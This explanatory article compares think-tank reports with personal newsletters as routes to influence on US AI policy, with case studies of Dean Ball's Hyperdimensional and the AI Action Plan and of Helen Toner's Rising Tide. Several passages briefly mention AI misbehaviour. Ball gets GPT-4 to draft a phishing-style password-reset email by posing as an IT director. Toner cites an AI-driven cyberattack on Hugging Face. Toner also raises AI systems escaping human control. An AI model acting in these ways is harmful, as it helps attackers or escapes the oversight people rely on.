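# Personal Newsletters and Think-Tank Reports as Routes to Influence on AI Policy

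## How think-tank reports and personal newsletters reach policymakers

A think tank is an organisation that researches public policy and tries to persuade government to use its findings. It usually publishes its work as reports, which appear under the institution's name after internal or outside review and normally include recommendations. A personal newsletter is a series of essays that one named author emails to subscribers and posts online without needing an institution's approval. Many people who work on AI governance now write both.

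Jack Clark, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, started the weekly newsletter Import AI in 2016, summarising research papers and commenting on what they might mean for policy. A later group wrote mainly about governance on Substack, a platform that handles an author's mailing list and payments. Dean Ball, who later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), started Hyperdimensional in January 2024. Miles Brundage had a Substack by October 2024, around the time he left OpenAI. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), launched Rising Tide in April 2025.

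### Making and using a think-tank report

A think-tank report usually starts with a grant from a foundation, company, government agency or private donor, either for the institution's general costs or for work on a particular question. Researchers settle the scope, read existing work, collect data or interview people, and write a draft. Colleagues comment on it, and many institutions also send it to outside experts who can ask for changes. Some think tanks run something close to academic peer review, while others rely on a manager's approval. Editors then prepare the text and a summary. A short brief may take a few weeks and a large study more than a year.

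In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published a report on the automation of AI research that has a typical structure. It opens with an executive summary, presents the evidence, and makes 23 numbered recommendations, most of them addressed to a named body. One is for Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year. Others concern the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. A congressional aide who works on budgets can go straight to the recommendation that concerns her.

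Publication often comes near the middle of the process. Authors also visit congressional offices and agencies to give private briefings, where staff can ask questions they would not ask in public. A committee may invite an author to testify, which puts a written statement on the record and lets members question the author. An office drafting legislation may send the author its text and ask what is wrong with it. Most American think tanks are charities, so tax law limits how much they may lobby, but it lets them give technical advice when a committee requests it in writing.

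Think tanks compete with lobbyists to supply Congress with subject expertise, and Congress has reason to want it. Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, counts 1,170 House committee staff in 2023, down from 2,233 in 1992. Lenhart, who was a technologist and aide in Congress from 2020 to 2023, argues that committees have too few subject experts as a result, and that lobbyists commonly influence bills heavily or write them. As an example of how much expertise a well-staffed inquiry can use, she cites the House antitrust subcommittee's investigation of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook, which took submissions from 60 antitrust experts.

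### Writing and sending a personal newsletter

Publishing a newsletter takes far fewer steps than publishing a think-tank report. The author picks a subject, often something that happened that week, writes an essay about it and sends it out. Some authors show drafts to friends, and some have employers that review what staff publish. But the format doesn't require any review, and an essay can reach readers on the day the author finishes it.

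Columbia Journalism Review's *Digital Platforms and Journalistic Careers* (2022), which draws on interviews with 52 journalists who wrote newsletters, reports that Substack writers control their subscription lists, archives and the rights to their work. Writers can choose whether to charge readers, and Substack typically takes 10 percent of subscription fees. The researchers also sorted 2,686 active Substack newsletters by topic in 2021 and found that technology was the most active category, perhaps because a technology writer needs little more than a computer and an internet connection.

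Newsletter writers control their subscriber lists, so they can reach the same people the following week and keep them when they change jobs or platforms. Subscribers can also reply by email, which may be the most useful part for a policy writer. A reader inside an agency or an AI company can point out an error or explain how a rule works in practice, and the writer can use that in the next essay.

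Readers also pass essays on. In a survey reported in National Journal's *Washington in the Information Age* (2017), 91 percent of Washington policy professionals said they relied on email to share important news with colleagues, and 16 percent said they relied on social media. Podcasts spread essays further, because hosts need guests with something recent to discuss. Beecher Local's *Washington insiders* (2026) describes a poll of 400 Washington insiders in which half said podcasts rival or exceed traditional media in influence, and 36 percent called them their main source of information while commuting.

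### Measuring policy influence

Policy influence is a change in what officials decide, draft or discuss that would not have happened without the work in question. It is hard to show that a change depended on the work, because officials hear similar ideas from many people and seldom record where they got one. A writer whose proposal becomes law may also have simply predicted what the government was about to do anyway. Good evidence would be, for example, a clause that was missing from early drafts of a bill, appeared after a researcher proposed it, and that a staffer traces to the researcher. Outsiders rarely see this kind of evidence, so people rely on things they can count.

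Subscriber numbers, the obvious measure for newsletters, include people who never open the email and don't show who the readers are. One committee counsel may matter more to a bill than ten thousand subscribers with no role in government. After tweeting a statistic from an account with only 40 followers, a World Bank blogger made the related point that who passes a message on can matter more than how many people receive it at first.

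*Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?* (Doemeland and Trevino, 2014) examined 1,611 World Bank policy reports from fiscal years 2008 to 2012. Over 31 percent had no downloads, about 13 percent had at least 250, and almost 87 percent had no citations. A report can succeed with few downloads, so people go too far when they use these numbers to argue that nobody reads policy reports. Only 49 percent of the reports stated an aim of informing public debate, while 55 percent aimed to inform government policy, and a report for a finance ministry may need only a handful of readers, who receive it by email. The World Bank replied that it had never intended several of the reports for wide circulation, and that those meant for public debate had significantly more downloads. The study is also more than a decade old, and the World Bank is an imperfect stand-in for a think tank because it is a lender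 with its own client governments. The study does show that publishing a report on a website doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it.

Citations in government documents depend heavily on who is citing, though they seem like more solid evidence because someone in government wrote them. In a study quoted by IFLScience, policy documents from Democratic-controlled congressional committees were nearly 1.8 times more likely to cite science than those from Republican-controlled ones. In follow-up work described by Kellogg Insight, researchers examined roughly 425,000 citations in congressional and think-tank documents and found that only 6.7 percent of the cited papers were cited by both parties. A count of citations to think-tank reports would probably have the same problem and undercount what Republican offices use.

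Officials may also cite work to defend a decision they have already made, so a citation alone doesn't show that the research changed anything. TRIP (2018), a university research project at William & Mary, asked people who had served in the executive branch when it is important to seek out academic research. A third said it was very important for providing "external support for policy", and another 47 percent said it was somewhat important.

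Job offers are an imperfect measure of a newsletter's influence, though they may be the most tempting one because appointments are public and dramatic. An offer shows that someone with power noticed the writer. But administrations tend to hire people who already agree with them, and the hire may reflect a friend's recommendation or an earlier job. Think-tank staff get such offers too. *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report* (Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues, 2023) found that 29 percent of the senior officials who responded had at some point held a position at a think tank or private foundation. Whatever a writer achieves after joining the government also comes partly from holding office, so it is hard to credit to the essays.

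### What officials and staff read and trust

None of the available surveys of officials or legislative staff compares think-tank reports with personal newsletters. The surveys cover related categories, and most predate the current wave of AI newsletters.

In May and June 2017, National Journal surveyed 1,190 policy professionals in the Washington area, including 154 Capitol Hill staff, about what they used at different stages of preparing for a critical vote. Similar shares used e-newsletters (37 percent) and research reports or white papers (33 percent) to get up to speed quickly. More used reports than e-newsletters to form an opinion (62 percent versus 27 percent) and to influence others (42 percent versus 24 percent). Among the Hill staff alone, e-newsletters ranked fifth for getting up to speed, and reports ranked first for forming an opinion.

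This is a large gap at the stage that matters most, but the word "e-newsletters" makes it hard to interpret. In 2017 the word would have brought to mind the morning news briefings that political outlets send to Washington offices, rather than a 3,000-word essay by a single expert. People may use such an essay more like a white paper.

TRIP's survey asked about blogs, which are arguably closer to personal newsletters. Between November 2017 and January 2018, it collected responses from 625 people who had worked on trade, security or development policy under Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama. Think-tank reports were very important to the jobs of 42 percent of respondents, compared with 11 percent for blogs. Including those who answered "somewhat important" raises the figures to 95 and 54 percent. So blogs had an audience among senior officials, but few depended on them. About 30 percent said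 they visited blogs or other new media by international relations scholars at least a few times a week.

*Surround Sound* (2019) reports a poll of 87 congressional staffers and 86 federal employees that the Public Affairs Council conducted with Morning Consult in March 2019. Of those polled, 79 percent trusted think tanks as sources of policy information, 61 percent trusted lobbyists, and 55 percent trusted online sources with no link to the news media. The most trusted sources were the government's audit office, at 90 percent, and Congress's research service, at 88 percent. The margin of error was seven points, so the gap between think tanks and independent online sources is probably real, although "online sources" covers everything from expert essays to anonymous posts.

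Newer surveys offer less evidence. Avey and colleagues surveyed 291 current and former senior officials in late 2022 and early 2023, with a response rate of about 8 percent. They asked for the officials' main sources of international news but did not offer newsletters as an answer. Pew Research Center (2026) did not ask Americans about email newsletters until August 2025. The lobbying and communications firm Avoq (2026) reports that Republican policy insiders read newsletters significantly more than other news sources, and that Democratic insiders are more likely to follow opinion leaders through newsletters and articles. These findings hint that newsletter reading is growing among policy insiders, but Avoq's press release gives no sample size or percentages for either claim, and the firm sells advice on reaching these audiences.

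*Washington's Media Maze*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a survey that asked people where they would look for information they needed within two hours. Respondents overwhelmingly chose major news sites and internet searches, and only about 10 percent mentioned an academic expert. When they had a couple of days, think tanks and academic experts became the leading sources, at about 65 percent. The article adds that Hill staff are unlikely to read a report right away if its topic is not on the agenda when it comes out, but may find it valuable later. A newsletter author can publish when the topic is on the agenda, and people who need information within two hours could find the essay through a search engine, but this is an inference from the survey that nobody seems to have tested.

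### Authenticity and advocacy

*For Expertise to Matter, Nonpartisan Institutions Need New Communications Strategies* (DiResta and Kleinfeld, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that think tanks should worry about their format losing its authority. For most of the twentieth century, in their account, institutions produced research, newspapers and television programmes decided which of it deserved attention, and their approval made it credible. Now individuals build their own audiences. As trust in institutions fell, many people came to see polished statements as evasive and informality and speed as signs of sincerity. DiResta and Kleinfeld conclude that legitimacy goes to those who master "resonance, immediacy, emotional connection, and authenticity", and that institutions which depend on public support must adapt or become irrelevant.

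Avoq's *LinkedIn emerges as the only shared platform* (2025) reports that individual influencers often do more than institutions to drive what Washington policy insiders "see, share and believe".

Most of this argument concerns the mass public, but a small number of officials and staff settle much of the detail of AI policy. DiResta and Kleinfeld concede that reports and op-eds still matter in "elite technocratic circles". The surveys also suggest that insiders separate influence from trust. In the 2026 poll that Beecher Local describes, 53 percent said social media had passed traditional media in shaping politics and policy, but only 9 percent trusted social media the most. An aide may watch what is spreading online and still want a document with an institution's name on it before advising a senator. DiResta and Kleinfeld answer that politicians, whatever they read themselves, must reason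 with voters who live in the new media environment. That seems right for issues on which voters have strong views, such as data centres, but it applies less to the wording of an audit requirement.

The personal policy newsletter also only partly fits their theory. It is quick and has a recognisable voice, but it is long, technical and usually written by someone with conventional credentials.

Some people who lobby for AI safety laws make a different criticism, that reports and newsletters influence legislators only indirectly. A general paper on AI risk might help a policy analyst, who might help someone drafting a bill, who might help the advocate who finally talks to a member of Congress, and some of the effect is lost at each step. The paper's value also depends on how many advocates it helps. If it makes each one 2 percent more effective, it is worth one extra advocate when there are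 50 of them, but only a fifth of one when there are ten. These critics think the field has too many researchers and too few people meeting with officials. They say researchers who believe they influence policy should ask themselves which officials they spoke to this month and what those officials now plan to do differently.

In the Public Affairs Council poll, 81 percent of congressional staffers called reports from prominent think tanks influential on a member's position, and 75 percent said the same of lobbyists' visits. Only 87 staffers answered, so the six-point difference means little, but the 81 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that reports have almost no effect. When Avey and colleagues asked officials how think-tank researchers should contribute to policy, 88 percent chose publications and 33 percent chose lobbying Congress. A survey of congressional staff in GW Today's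 *Credibility on Capitol Hill* also found that reliable information mattered more than money or a lobbyist's reputation.

Staff would like these answers to be true of themselves, which makes the answers somewhat less reliable. The Public Affairs Council also asked about "prominent" think tanks, so the answers don't cover the typical report. The advocates' point probably holds for papers that address no particular decision and that nobody follows up. It is much weaker for a report that makes specific recommendations and whose authors then brief the relevant offices, because the researcher is then also the advocate. Some newsletter authors give such briefings too, but publishing a newsletter doesn't require them.

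### Who pays, and what follows

Foundations, companies, governments and individual donors pay for think-tank reports. Funders may dictate a report's conclusions, but a subtler and probably more common problem is that they influence which questions researchers ask. Review does little about this, because reviewers judge how well a draft answers its question and don't see the projects that were never funded. General grants and published donor lists reduce the problem, but staff at an institution that needs its funding renewed next year still know what its donors care about.

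Some donors in AI policy have ties to AI companies. Crozier (2026) reported in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about the possible harms of AI. An institution's name on a report therefore does not guarantee independence from the industry. Industry-linked backing does not make a warning false, and companies that oppose regulation can also fund research.

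A few newsletter authors live on subscriptions. DiResta and Kleinfeld report that by October 2024, about 18,000 people were paying for the journalist Matthew Yglesias's newsletter, which earned him more than $1 million a year after costs. Subscriptions free authors from donors but make them depend on readers, who may leave if an author changes sides on an issue they care about. Other authors take sponsorship. DiResta and Kleinfeld note that online creators who live on advertising and sponsors sometimes fail to disclose the arrangements. Newsletter authors have no institution to make them disclose theirs.

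In the most common arrangement for policy writers, which may also be the least visible, someone else pays the writer's salary. Columbia Journalism Review found that journalists who used newsletters to advance their careers mostly gave them away free. An AI policy writer in that position depends on a think tank, a company or consulting clients for income, and may hope for a government job. The conflict of interest then involves the writer's current or future employer, and readers can judge it only if the writer discloses it.

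### Newsletters from think tanks

Think tanks have borrowed the newsletter format. CSET publishes *policy.ai*, a monthly newsletter by Alex Friedland on AI, emerging technology and security policy. Past issues covered chip exports to China, the failure of a House proposal for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and Anthropic's settlement of a lawsuit over training data. Like a personal newsletter, it has a named author, regular contact with subscribers and some attitude (one headline refers to OpenAI's "botched" update of a model). But it is mainly a news digest under CSET's name, and CSET would keep the subscriber list if Friedland left, whereas an author on Substack keeps their own.

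IFP tried something closer to the personal newsletter in 2026, when the economist Noah Smith published its report on automated AI research as guest posts on his own newsletter. Smith wrote a short introduction and sent the posts to his mailing list. They were prompted by a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose systems, asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of IFP wrote the first post, which assessed the letter's claims. They wrote the second, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, with Tao Burga, Arthur Tellis, Ben Schifman, Jonah Weinbaum and Olivia Scharfman. It set out the recommendations under the same seven headings as the full report and linked to that report. The proposals were the same in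 both versions, including the $84 million for CAISI.

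## Dean Ball's Hyperdimensional and the White House AI Action Plan

Dean Ball started Hyperdimensional in January 2024, when he was a think-tank manager who had published a few op-eds. In April 2025 he joined OSTP, the White House science office, and led the drafting of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's federal AI strategy. The administration published the plan on 23 July 2025, and Ball left OSTP on 11 August. He then became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology-policy think tank, and moved to OpenAI in July 2026.

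Ball's newsletter seems to have mattered a good deal in getting him into the White House, but he also had a policy career, a think-tank post and the right politics, and he probably needed all of them. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, the host, Nathan Labenz, calls him "living proof" that a talented newcomer to AI can reach the highest levels of influence in about a year.

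### Starting the newsletter

Ball had worked in policy institutions for about a decade. In his first Hyperdimensional post, he listed six years at the Manhattan Institute, a period running the Calvin Coolidge Presidential Foundation, and his job at the time, working on state and local policy at Stanford's Hoover Institution. In most of this work, he managed research rather than writing it.

In 2023 Ball decided to become a full-time writer on AI policy. He first tried the conventional route, presenting a paper at a small political theory conference, placing op-eds, and talking to think-tank executives about jobs. The most promising job fell through on 8 January 2024. As he recalls in his essay *One Down, Many To Go* (2024), reposted by the Foundation for American Innovation, he decided that he would have to write every week "in a medium I alone controlled". He launched the newsletter the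 next day.

Ball was still working at Hoover when he launched Hyperdimensional and for at least the first month afterward, although Labenz says he quit his job to write it. A think tank was therefore paying his salary while he found out whether the newsletter would attract readers.

Hyperdimensional began with 40 subscribers and had more than 3,200 by 19 December 2024. When Ball joined OSTP, he told readers that he had published 75 essays in 16 months and that his audience had passed 7,500. That is less than half the number who paid for Matthew Yglesias's newsletter in 2024. Ball says his readers were unusually expert and wrote to him every week with questions and corrections. Outsiders can't check his subscriber list, but the people who took up his essays on a California bill give some idea of who was reading.

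### The essays against SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to stop the most powerful AI models from causing catastrophes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists three advocacy groups as co-sponsors, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The first version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, as well as models of similar ability trained with less computing.

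Before training such a model, a developer could certify that it had reasonably excluded the possibility of "hazardous capabilities". These included helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties and enabling cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. A developer that could not certify this would have to follow a longer list of rules, such as keeping the ability to shut the model down. A new state office would oversee this process and charge developers fees to pay for it.

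The same week, Ball published *California's Effort to Strangle AI* on Hyperdimensional. He argued that the bill would soon reach startups, because small models keep catching up with older large ones. He also argued that nobody can rule out every misuse of a general-purpose tool before it exists. To illustrate, he posed as the IT director of a wastewater plant and got GPT-4 to write employees a password-reset email that a hacker could use for phishing. The bill, he added, would in effect outlaw new open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

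The essay shows what an author can gain and lose by publishing this fast. Ball wrote that a developer who turned out to be wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony, because the certificate was made under penalty of perjury. This was an overstatement, since perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement. Ball had warned readers that he was not a lawyer. A legal reviewer would probably have caught the mistake, but review would also have delayed the essay. Kohler (2024) discussed the bill in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary published in September, seven months after Ball's essay. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Kohler, who was writing about a debate that had barely begun in February.

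Other outlets then spread Ball's criticism. In April the economics blog Marginal Revolution ran *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). Tyler Cowen, who co-writes the blog, is also faculty director of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University that Ball joined as a research fellow around this time. Ball also wrote an op-ed for the Orange County Register. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, cited the op-ed in its case against the bill, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, and introduced Ball as a fellow at George Mason. The group evidently thought that mentioning a newspaper and a university would be more persuasive than mentioning a Substack.

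Labenz credits Ball's early criticism with getting open-source advocates interested in the bill, and says this eventually led to several rounds of revisions. He also says Ball, unlike most opponents, softened his criticism as the bill improved. On the podcast, Ball debated the bill with Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of its co-sponsors. The legislature passed an amended version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

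Ball was one of the bill's many opponents, some of whom had far more power. From the New World, a newsletter that campaigned against the bill, names the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng among them, and reports that the startup investors Y Combinator and a16z each sent open letters with hundreds of startups. It also refers readers to Ball for a full list of the bill's changes. This suggests that Ball played a modest but real role by reading the bill early and closely and producing work that people with more influence could use.

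### How Ball got the job

Ball says he never asked for a job in the administration. Soon after the November 2024 election, he published an essay called *Here's What I Think We Should Do*. He told Labenz that some people he knew who were joining the administration then got in touch. Through them he talked with Michael Kratsios, the incoming director of OSTP, who asked whether Ball would like to join the government.

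This is good evidence that the newsletter helped, since the essay prompted the conversations. But the account is Ball's own, and the people who contacted him already knew him. He was by then a Mercatus fellow and a nonresident fellow at FAI, and his decade in conservative and libertarian institutions would have given him many acquaintances of this kind.

His politics also suited the administration. In an interview on his last day in government, published as *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), he said he had been a conservative since he was 18. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said that White House personnel staff ask candidates questions to check their loyalty, and that his interviewers wanted to know whether he could predict the president's position on an issue. An equally good writer who had spent 2024 campaigning for SB 1047 would have had little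 chance of being hired.

Ball was willing to criticize the new administration. Nihill reported in *OSTP taps policy scholar Dean Ball as AI, emerging tech advisor* that Ball had warned that the administration's dismissals of recently hired staff could threaten the existence of the US AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body. He says he would have published the post-election essay even if Kamala Harris had won, though with less hope of seeing the proposals adopted.

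Even after Kratsios made the offer, it took months to arrange the job, through a process that did not depend on Ball's newsletter subscribers. OSTP has a small budget set by Congress, so many of its staff formally belong to another agency, a university or a nonprofit. Ball seems to have come in through the National Science Foundation, since his biography lists a post there as strategic adviser.

Ball's think-tank career alone had not been enough either, since after ten years of it he could not get hired to write about AI. The newsletter gave him a body of published work on AI within months, and his career helped that work reach people who could hire him. His case is therefore weak evidence that someone without his connections could do the same.

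### From the essays to the Action Plan

Ball told Statecraft that he had done most of the research behind the plan before he entered the White House. His essays contain some of the plan's ideas, which is consistent with his account, but think tanks and politicians had many of the same ideas.

State regulation is the clearest case. Ball attacked SB 1047 for most of 2024, and he and two co-authors drafted a federal bill to override state laws like it. They published the bill with a policy brief because, as one of the three explained in From the New World, their side had produced plenty of evidence but few proposals. In the Action Plan, the administration told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, and to limit the money where those rules might undermine the funding's purpose. This is much weaker than overriding state law, which would take an act of Congress. House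 Republicans had proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation before the plan came out, so the administration hardly needed to get the idea from Ball.

The wording matches more closely on open-source AI. In Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* (November 2024), Ball pointed readers to an op-ed in which he and Keegan McBride discussed the "geostrategic value" of open-source AI to the country. The same phrase appears in the plan's section on open models, where the administration promises to create a supportive environment for them. Ball seems to have brought the argument with him, though he had published it as a co-written op-ed in Just Security rather than as a newsletter essay.

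The plan also assigned the AI Safety Institute, by then renamed CAISI, to test frontier models for national-security risks. Ball had defended the institute in his newsletter. But the Washington Examiner's *AI governance at a crossroads* described a similar testing role for it before the plan appeared, so others in the administration had already decided to keep the institute.

On energy and infrastructure, institutions seem to have contributed more than the newsletter did. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A Trump 2.0 Agenda For Artificial Intelligence* recommended more energy production and faster permits. FAI made energy and computing infrastructure a main part of its recommendations for the plan, noting that China had added a record 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024. OSTP received a little over 10,000 public comments, and Ball says a small number were extremely useful.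 He singles out those with specific, practical suggestions about power for data centres, a subject on which he needed to catch up. A 2024 Manhattan Institute playbook had already covered the use of AI in government and defence, another theme of the plan.

Ball says the plan came from many people campaigning for their own ideas. His essays were one of many sources, but he was also the person who chose among them.

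### What Ball could do only from inside

President Trump ordered the plan in his first days in office and gave OSTP the lead. Ball then "held the pen" for most of the process, meaning he controlled the text. When two agencies asked for conflicting changes, he decided what the next draft would contain. He considered a section on agriculture but left it out because he didn't have enough proposals he was confident in.

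He also played down the use of federal land for data centres, which the think tank IFP had promoted. IFP wanted the government to attach security conditions to the leases. Ball doubted that land was the bottleneck, and thought companies would regret having the federal government as a landlord. IFP's staff replied that the real advantage of federal land is that one authority can approve everything. Despite Ball's control of the Action Plan, in September 2025 the Energy Department invited proposals for AI data centres at Idaho National Laboratory and required bidders to submit a security plan, which is close to what IFP had wanted.

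Ball recalls in a Hyperdimensional essay about his White House work that his first draft of the Action Plan took roughly two weeks. He told Statecraft that by late April the text was about three-quarters the same as the final version. Getting agencies to agree to it took another two and a half months.

Ball split the plan into 20 to 40 separate negotiations. Each agency saw the recommendations that concerned it, along with the others under the same objective, and got the full text only at the end. This made leaks less likely and kept every department from commenting on the whole plan. He also used AI models to simulate agencies' objections before he heard the real ones. The final plan had more than 90 recommendations, which agencies could carry out with their existing powers and money.

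Attending meetings mattered because OSTP has almost no formal power. Ball visited agencies in person and tried to be useful enough that colleagues wanted him at their meetings. He estimates that the White House chief of staff plans about ten days ahead. A staffer might get 20 or 30 minutes to think about a question on his first day, but five at most by the end of his first month. At any given time, Ball had 30 to 40 unread messages from people who wanted something from him. Someone working like this cannot wait for a think tank to begin a study and is unlikely to read a long essay that arrives that morning.

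Ball advises anyone entering government to work out their policy ideas beforehand, and a newsletter can help a great deal with this. He had spent 16 months choosing positions, defending them in public and hearing from readers who disagreed, so he could answer colleagues' questions quickly. Writing a long report might have prepared him just as well on one subject, but probably not on the dozens that the plan covers.

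Ball had to stop publishing Hyperdimensional when he joined the administration, and he told subscribers that his earlier essays did not represent its policy. In *Know Thyself*, a Hyperdimensional post about leaving the government, he wrote that he had missed public feedback and scrutiny. His main reason for leaving, though, was that he doubted he was the best person to carry out the plan. He and his wife were also expecting their first child.

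Drafting the plan gave Ball little control over what the government did next. In June 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he estimated that the government had done 30 to 40 percent of what he had hoped for. He was pleased with progress on nuclear energy, grid connections and military use of AI. But he complained that senior officials had gone against the spirit of the plan, most of all by imposing global export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice.

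Ball had meanwhile gone back to proposing policy from outside government. He published a draft federal bill on AI transparency and the limits of state regulation in the Hyperdimensional essay *Be It Enacted*. FAI reposted the essay on its site, so the same text was both a newsletter post and a think-tank publication. He also testified before Congress in November 2025.

### Independence at OpenAI

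On 6 July 2026 Ball became head of Strategic Futures, a small new team at OpenAI that works on catastrophic risk, the automation of AI research, effects on jobs, and the company's relations with government. He reports to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and keeps a nonresident fellowship at FAI. He wrote in the Hyperdimensional post *That Untravell'd World* that nobody at OpenAI approves or edits his newsletter, X posts or forthcoming book, and that he may disagree with the company in public. He says he would have turned down the job without these terms.

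There are exceptions. Ball may be unable to discuss lawsuits involving OpenAI, and he cannot reveal unreleased products or other confidential plans. Most employers would insist on similar limits. Hyperdimensional's readers still lose a lot, because Ball took the job to learn how a frontier AI company works from the inside, and some of what he learns will fall under these exceptions.

Others may doubt the arrangement simply because OpenAI now pays him. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* observed that the company "just got someone who knows government on their side". Even when an employer doesn't approve a writer's drafts, the writer may avoid subjects that would cause trouble at work. Ball replies in part that he already shared many of OpenAI's goals, so he expects no stark disagreements. That is a fair reason to take the job, but it also makes it hard for readers to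 tell whether he agrees with OpenAI or is being careful. He concedes that he will have to find the right tone for the role, as he did in the White House, but says that he alone will decide what it is. Kwon told Axios that it was good that he and Ball would not always agree.

In the June interview, which Ball gave after accepting the job, he criticised Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, for a safeguard that degraded its Fable model's output, and used it as an example of anti-competitive conduct presented as safety. Readers could reasonably wonder about his motives, and the question will keep coming up. But in the same interview he said he would have resigned from the White House over the government's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Labenz says OpenAI did not ask to review the episode and had not seen it before it came out.

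Ball now also writes for his employer, OpenAI. His team launched a blog, Intelligence Age, on the company's website on 20 August 2026. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) writes that the blog's central question is how a free society should change to protect individual rights once AI can do most of the work that governments and companies need people for. He argues that rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and could lose their reason to bargain with the public if machines replace these people. He also writes that no single company or small group of companies should control the economy, which is an awkward principle for OpenAI to publish given its own size.

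According to a notice above the post, it gives the author's views rather than OpenAI's, as later posts generally will. This is a weaker guarantee than the one Ball gave for Hyperdimensional, because it does not rule out someone at OpenAI approving posts before they are published.

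## Helen Toner's Rising Tide alongside a university think tank

Helen Toner helped found CSET, the Georgetown think tank, in 2019. She joined OpenAI's board in 2021, and in November 2023 she and three other directors voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, though he soon returned. According to CSET (2025), she became its interim executive director on 2 September 2025. By August 2026, CSET's staff page listed her as executive director.

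Toner writes about many of the same subjects in Rising Tide and at CSET, so comparing the two makes it easier to separate the effects of the format from those of the author. In a description reproduced on Newsletterly's directory page *Helen Toner*, she calls the newsletter an experiment where she will "think in public" and share more speculative ideas, including some outside CSET's focus on national security. She says she will keep publishing carefully reviewed work with CSET, which she calls her real job.

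Toner's *Rising Tide* (2025) opened with three posts between 1 and 5 April. She published four more by the end of June, and a guest essay by Miranda Bogen on personalised AI followed in July. In May 2026 Newsletterly listed the newsletter as inactive and dated its last post to five months earlier. If that is right, Toner last posted around December 2025, after she took over CSET. Her new job is the most likely reason she stopped. She has kept writing opinion pieces, but for outlets with editors. In a July 2026 op-ed for Fortune, summarised in CSET's *Helen Toner* (2026), she cited an AI-driven cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face to argue that oversight should cover the systems companies use internally, as well as tests before release.

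### The adaptation buffer

Toner's best-known newsletter idea comes from the last of the launch posts, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that advanced AI will eventually help terrorists hack critical infrastructure or make bioweapons, that some will try, and that one success could kill millions. But she rejects the conclusion many people in AI safety draw from this, that governments must stop such models from spreading.

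Her example is a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, published about a month earlier, in March 2025. They propose tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and building safeguards that stop models from helping attackers. A month is fast for a reply to a long strategy paper, and Toner had just returned from four and a half months of parental leave, as she mentions in The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, an interview recorded shortly before the launch.

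Her objection rests on two opposing cost trends. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but once someone has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner writes that it often takes only a couple of years to go from needing a world-class computing cluster to needing only a gaming chip in a laptop. A government can therefore watch the frontier by concentrating on a few huge clusters, but to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, out of everyone's hands, it has to control more people and more computers every year.

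To show where this leads, Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first inspectors could watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner proposes that governments use the adaptation buffer instead of trying to make it permanent. The buffer is the time between when a dangerous ability first appears in frontier AI and when it becomes cheap and widespread. In practice she counts from a little earlier, once people can clearly forecast the ability. In April 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, and cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

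Governments could use the buffer to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and help utilities improve their cybersecurity. They could also lengthen the buffer by improving their forecasts, or by keeping the newest models closed for a while, which Toner supports and calls "precautionary friction".

After listing these measures, Toner writes that they "are not actually the right recommendations", because she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. She credits several of the biosecurity ideas to Batalis, presumably Steph Batalis, a research fellow at CSET. A think-tank report would be unlikely to make recommendations and then disown them. The newsletter let her publish the general argument without first finding specialists to work out the details, but a congressional aide looking for provisions to put in a bill would not find them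 there.

Toner acknowledges the idea's limits. It concerns misuse by people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control. It is not an argument against policies aimed at the frontier, such as export controls on the chips used in the largest clusters. She also acknowledges that several threats might arrive at once, or that the buffer might be too short.

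The last of these worries seems the most serious. In September 2025 Toner told the podcast 80,000 Hours that Chinese companies were probably six to 12 months behind the American frontier, and that DeepSeek had once matched a new kind of OpenAI model in about three months. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so its lag roughly indicates how long the buffer lasts. In a year, a government could buy a lot of masks but could hardly rebuild the security of every water utility.

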